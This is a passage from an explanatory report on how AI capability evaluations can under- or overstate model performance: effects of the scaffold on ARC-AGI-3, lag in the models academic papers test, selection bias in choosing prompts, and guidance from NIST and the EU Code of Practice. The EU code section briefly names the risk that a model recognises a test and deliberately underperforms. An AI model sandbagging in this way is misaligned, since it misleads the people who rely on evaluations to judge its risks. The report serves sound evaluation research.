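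A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's version. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, which is about 35 percentage points above the model's score with the official scaffold and about 10 above its score with OpenAI's version.

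OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found a large effect too. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a less public set of games with two scaffolds. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

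| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter scores 36 to 81 points higher. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. The Provider Adapter uses general features that OpenAI built for its models and needed no instructions written for particular games. Its gain is therefore easier to attribute to a weakness in the Standard harness than the gain on SWE-bench Verified, where a scaffold may be fitted to the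 benchmark.

ARC Prize nevertheless keeps the Standard harness, because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and now publishes both scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92. Comparing the two models at their best would require Sol's score in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's 38.3% suggests that this score would be well above 7.8%, although that test used other games.

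The gap isn't always this large. METR found no clear gain from commercial scaffolds for two models. The gap also doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that the strongest Claude model was the most sensitive to its scaffold.

### Old models and missing settings

Readers of published research may also underestimate AI because the tested models are old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure how far each model was behind the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points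 apart.

Only 746 of these papers stated when testing took place, and their median gap was 3.52 points. The larger figure depends on estimated dates for the other papers. But researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, so the smaller figure may not be typical either.

Gringras and Salahshoor call the overall problem the "publication elicitation gap", which covers old models, cheaper versions of current models and unreported settings. The 10.45 points measure only the difference between models, which would remain even if every paper had elicited its model perfectly. They therefore can't be added to the 29 points on SWE-bench Verified or the 37 on ARC-AGI-3.

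The audit also illustrates how several small weaknesses in a method could add up. If each of nine choices preserves 95% of a model's performance and the losses are independent, 63% is left. The researchers acknowledge that real choices interact, as they did for Astra. Turning its reasoning off lowered the score from 62.7% to 35.2% in the Standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. Scores close to 100% leave little room for differences, but a model also plausibly needs less new reasoning if it still has its earlier conclusions.

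### Choosing the winner on the same tasks

Searching for the maximum biases the result in the other direction. Suppose an evaluator tries several prompts on 15 tasks and reports the highest average. Each average contains some error, partly because the tasks happen to suit some prompts better than others and partly because of chance. In the earlier example of ranking prompts, the variance components were 36 for method by task and 100 for the residual, so these two sources give each average a standard error of $\sqrt{136/15}$, or about 3 points.

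If all the prompts are equally good, the winner is just the one with the luckiest error. For independent, normally distributed errors of 3 points, the winning score is too high by this much on average:

| Methods tried | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 6.7 |

A company that tries fifty prompts on its own model and three on a competitor's would gain an advantage of about four points from luck alone. The bias is smaller if the prompts are close variants of each other, because their errors are similar. More runs on the same tasks reduce the bias but can't remove it. Even with unlimited runs on the same 15 tasks, the top-scoring of ten equally good prompts would still score about 2.4 points too high, because it would be the prompt that best suits those tasks.

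Real methods usually differ in quality, which makes the search worthwhile. In the same example, prompts typically differ from the average prompt by 2 points. The highest-scoring of ten prompts then appears about 5.5 points better than average but is really only about 1.7 points better. The best of the ten is about 3.1 points better than average, so the evaluator often misses it and still reports a higher score than that prompt could achieve. An evaluation can thus report a score that is too high for the best method it tried but too low for the best one that exists, and evaluators shouldn't rely on the two errors to cancel.

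The evaluator can remove the first error by choosing the prompt on tuning tasks and then measuring it once on separate test tasks. The luck that helped the prompt win doesn't carry over to the new tasks, so the prompt's expected score there is 1.7 points above average, which is its true advantage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three groups that don't overlap: two to five tasks for first experiments, about 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It adds that these percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks matters more than the share.

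On small benchmarks, holding out questions for the final score makes that score noisy. A fifth of GPQA-Diamond is about 40 questions. With one run per question and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the final score is about 8 points, larger than the bias in the table. One remedy is to split the questions in half, choose a method on each half, test it on the other half and average the two results. This uses every question for the final score, but the result describes the tuning procedure rather than one particular prompt, since tuning on each half may produce a different prompt.

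Evaluators also have to keep the test tasks out of tuning. If they are disappointed by the final score, change the prompt and rerun the same test, they have tuned on the test tasks. Using separate tasks for tuning and testing doesn't correct for unequal tuning effort, because a team that tries fifty prompts will usually find a better one than a team that tries three.

Selection bias can't explain the large gaps described above. If nine equally good scaffolds were each tested on SWE-bench Verified with an error of 2 points, the best score would be about 3 points too high, far less than the 29-point gap. However, this estimate covers only submitted scaffolds, and their developers may have first tried many versions on the same public problems. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six scores in the Provider Adapter, and the six average 98.3%, so choosing the best adds less than two points.

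### The best method for which tasks?

Even an unbiased test score applies only to tasks like those in the test. In the table of twelve scores, for example, method 2 has the highest average on tasks A to C, with 45 points compared with 43.3 for method 3. An evaluator who tuned on these tasks would choose method 2, which is the worst of the three methods on task D, 21 points behind method 3.

The same thing can happen with real scaffolds. If provider errors count as wrong answers, ReAct was the best of Starace's three scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the easier GAIA questions and the worst on the harder ones. Those errors may partly explain the reversal, but even without them, results on the easier questions would hardly have predicted how far ReAct falls behind on the harder ones. The AI Security Institute likewise says that current elicitation methods transfer poorly across models and tasks.

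Splitting one benchmark at random doesn't reveal this problem, because the tuning and test tasks share a format and a range of difficulty. A stricter test holds back a whole group of tasks, such as the harder level or a second benchmark, to check whether the method still helps on tasks unlike those used for tuning.

An attacker can adapt the method to the one target they care about. If the twelve scores are true pass rates, the best single method averages 56% across the four tasks, while someone who knows the best method for each task gets 30%, 46%, 70% and 94%, an average of 60%. An evaluation that looks for a single best method can therefore underestimate what a person who is free to switch methods could achieve, even if its score contains no error.

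### What official guidance requires

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose own guide builds on NIST's, says that NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network's guide adopts three principles from NIST for designing evaluations: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the more comparable scaffold is further from how people use the model.

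The network's guide asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, what they changed and why, how each change affected the results, and why they chose the final version. Readers can then judge how much selection took place. Evaluators should also report the reasoning effort, the company that hosted the model, and whether its safeguards were on. Under the guide, evaluators who want to know how a model performs in ordinary use should elicit it to that level rather than to its maximum. Agentic evaluations are outside the guide's main scope, although all of the largest gaps described above come from tasks with many steps.

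The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. They must also at least match what relevant misusers could do, and the scaffolds and tools the model is likely to have in normal use. The code applies to companies that sign it, and the Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

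To support elicitation, the code says evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. The code doesn't set the size of this margin, and a gap measured on one benchmark is a weak basis for choosing it. The appendix on elicitation doesn't mention separate tuning tasks, though the glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one sign of a valid evaluation.

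Signatories to the code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the code's requirements. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such a score is a fair measure of what an attacker could do if they can recognise the successful attempt and tolerate the failed ones.

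Academic papers often omit even basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, and want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants depend on it.
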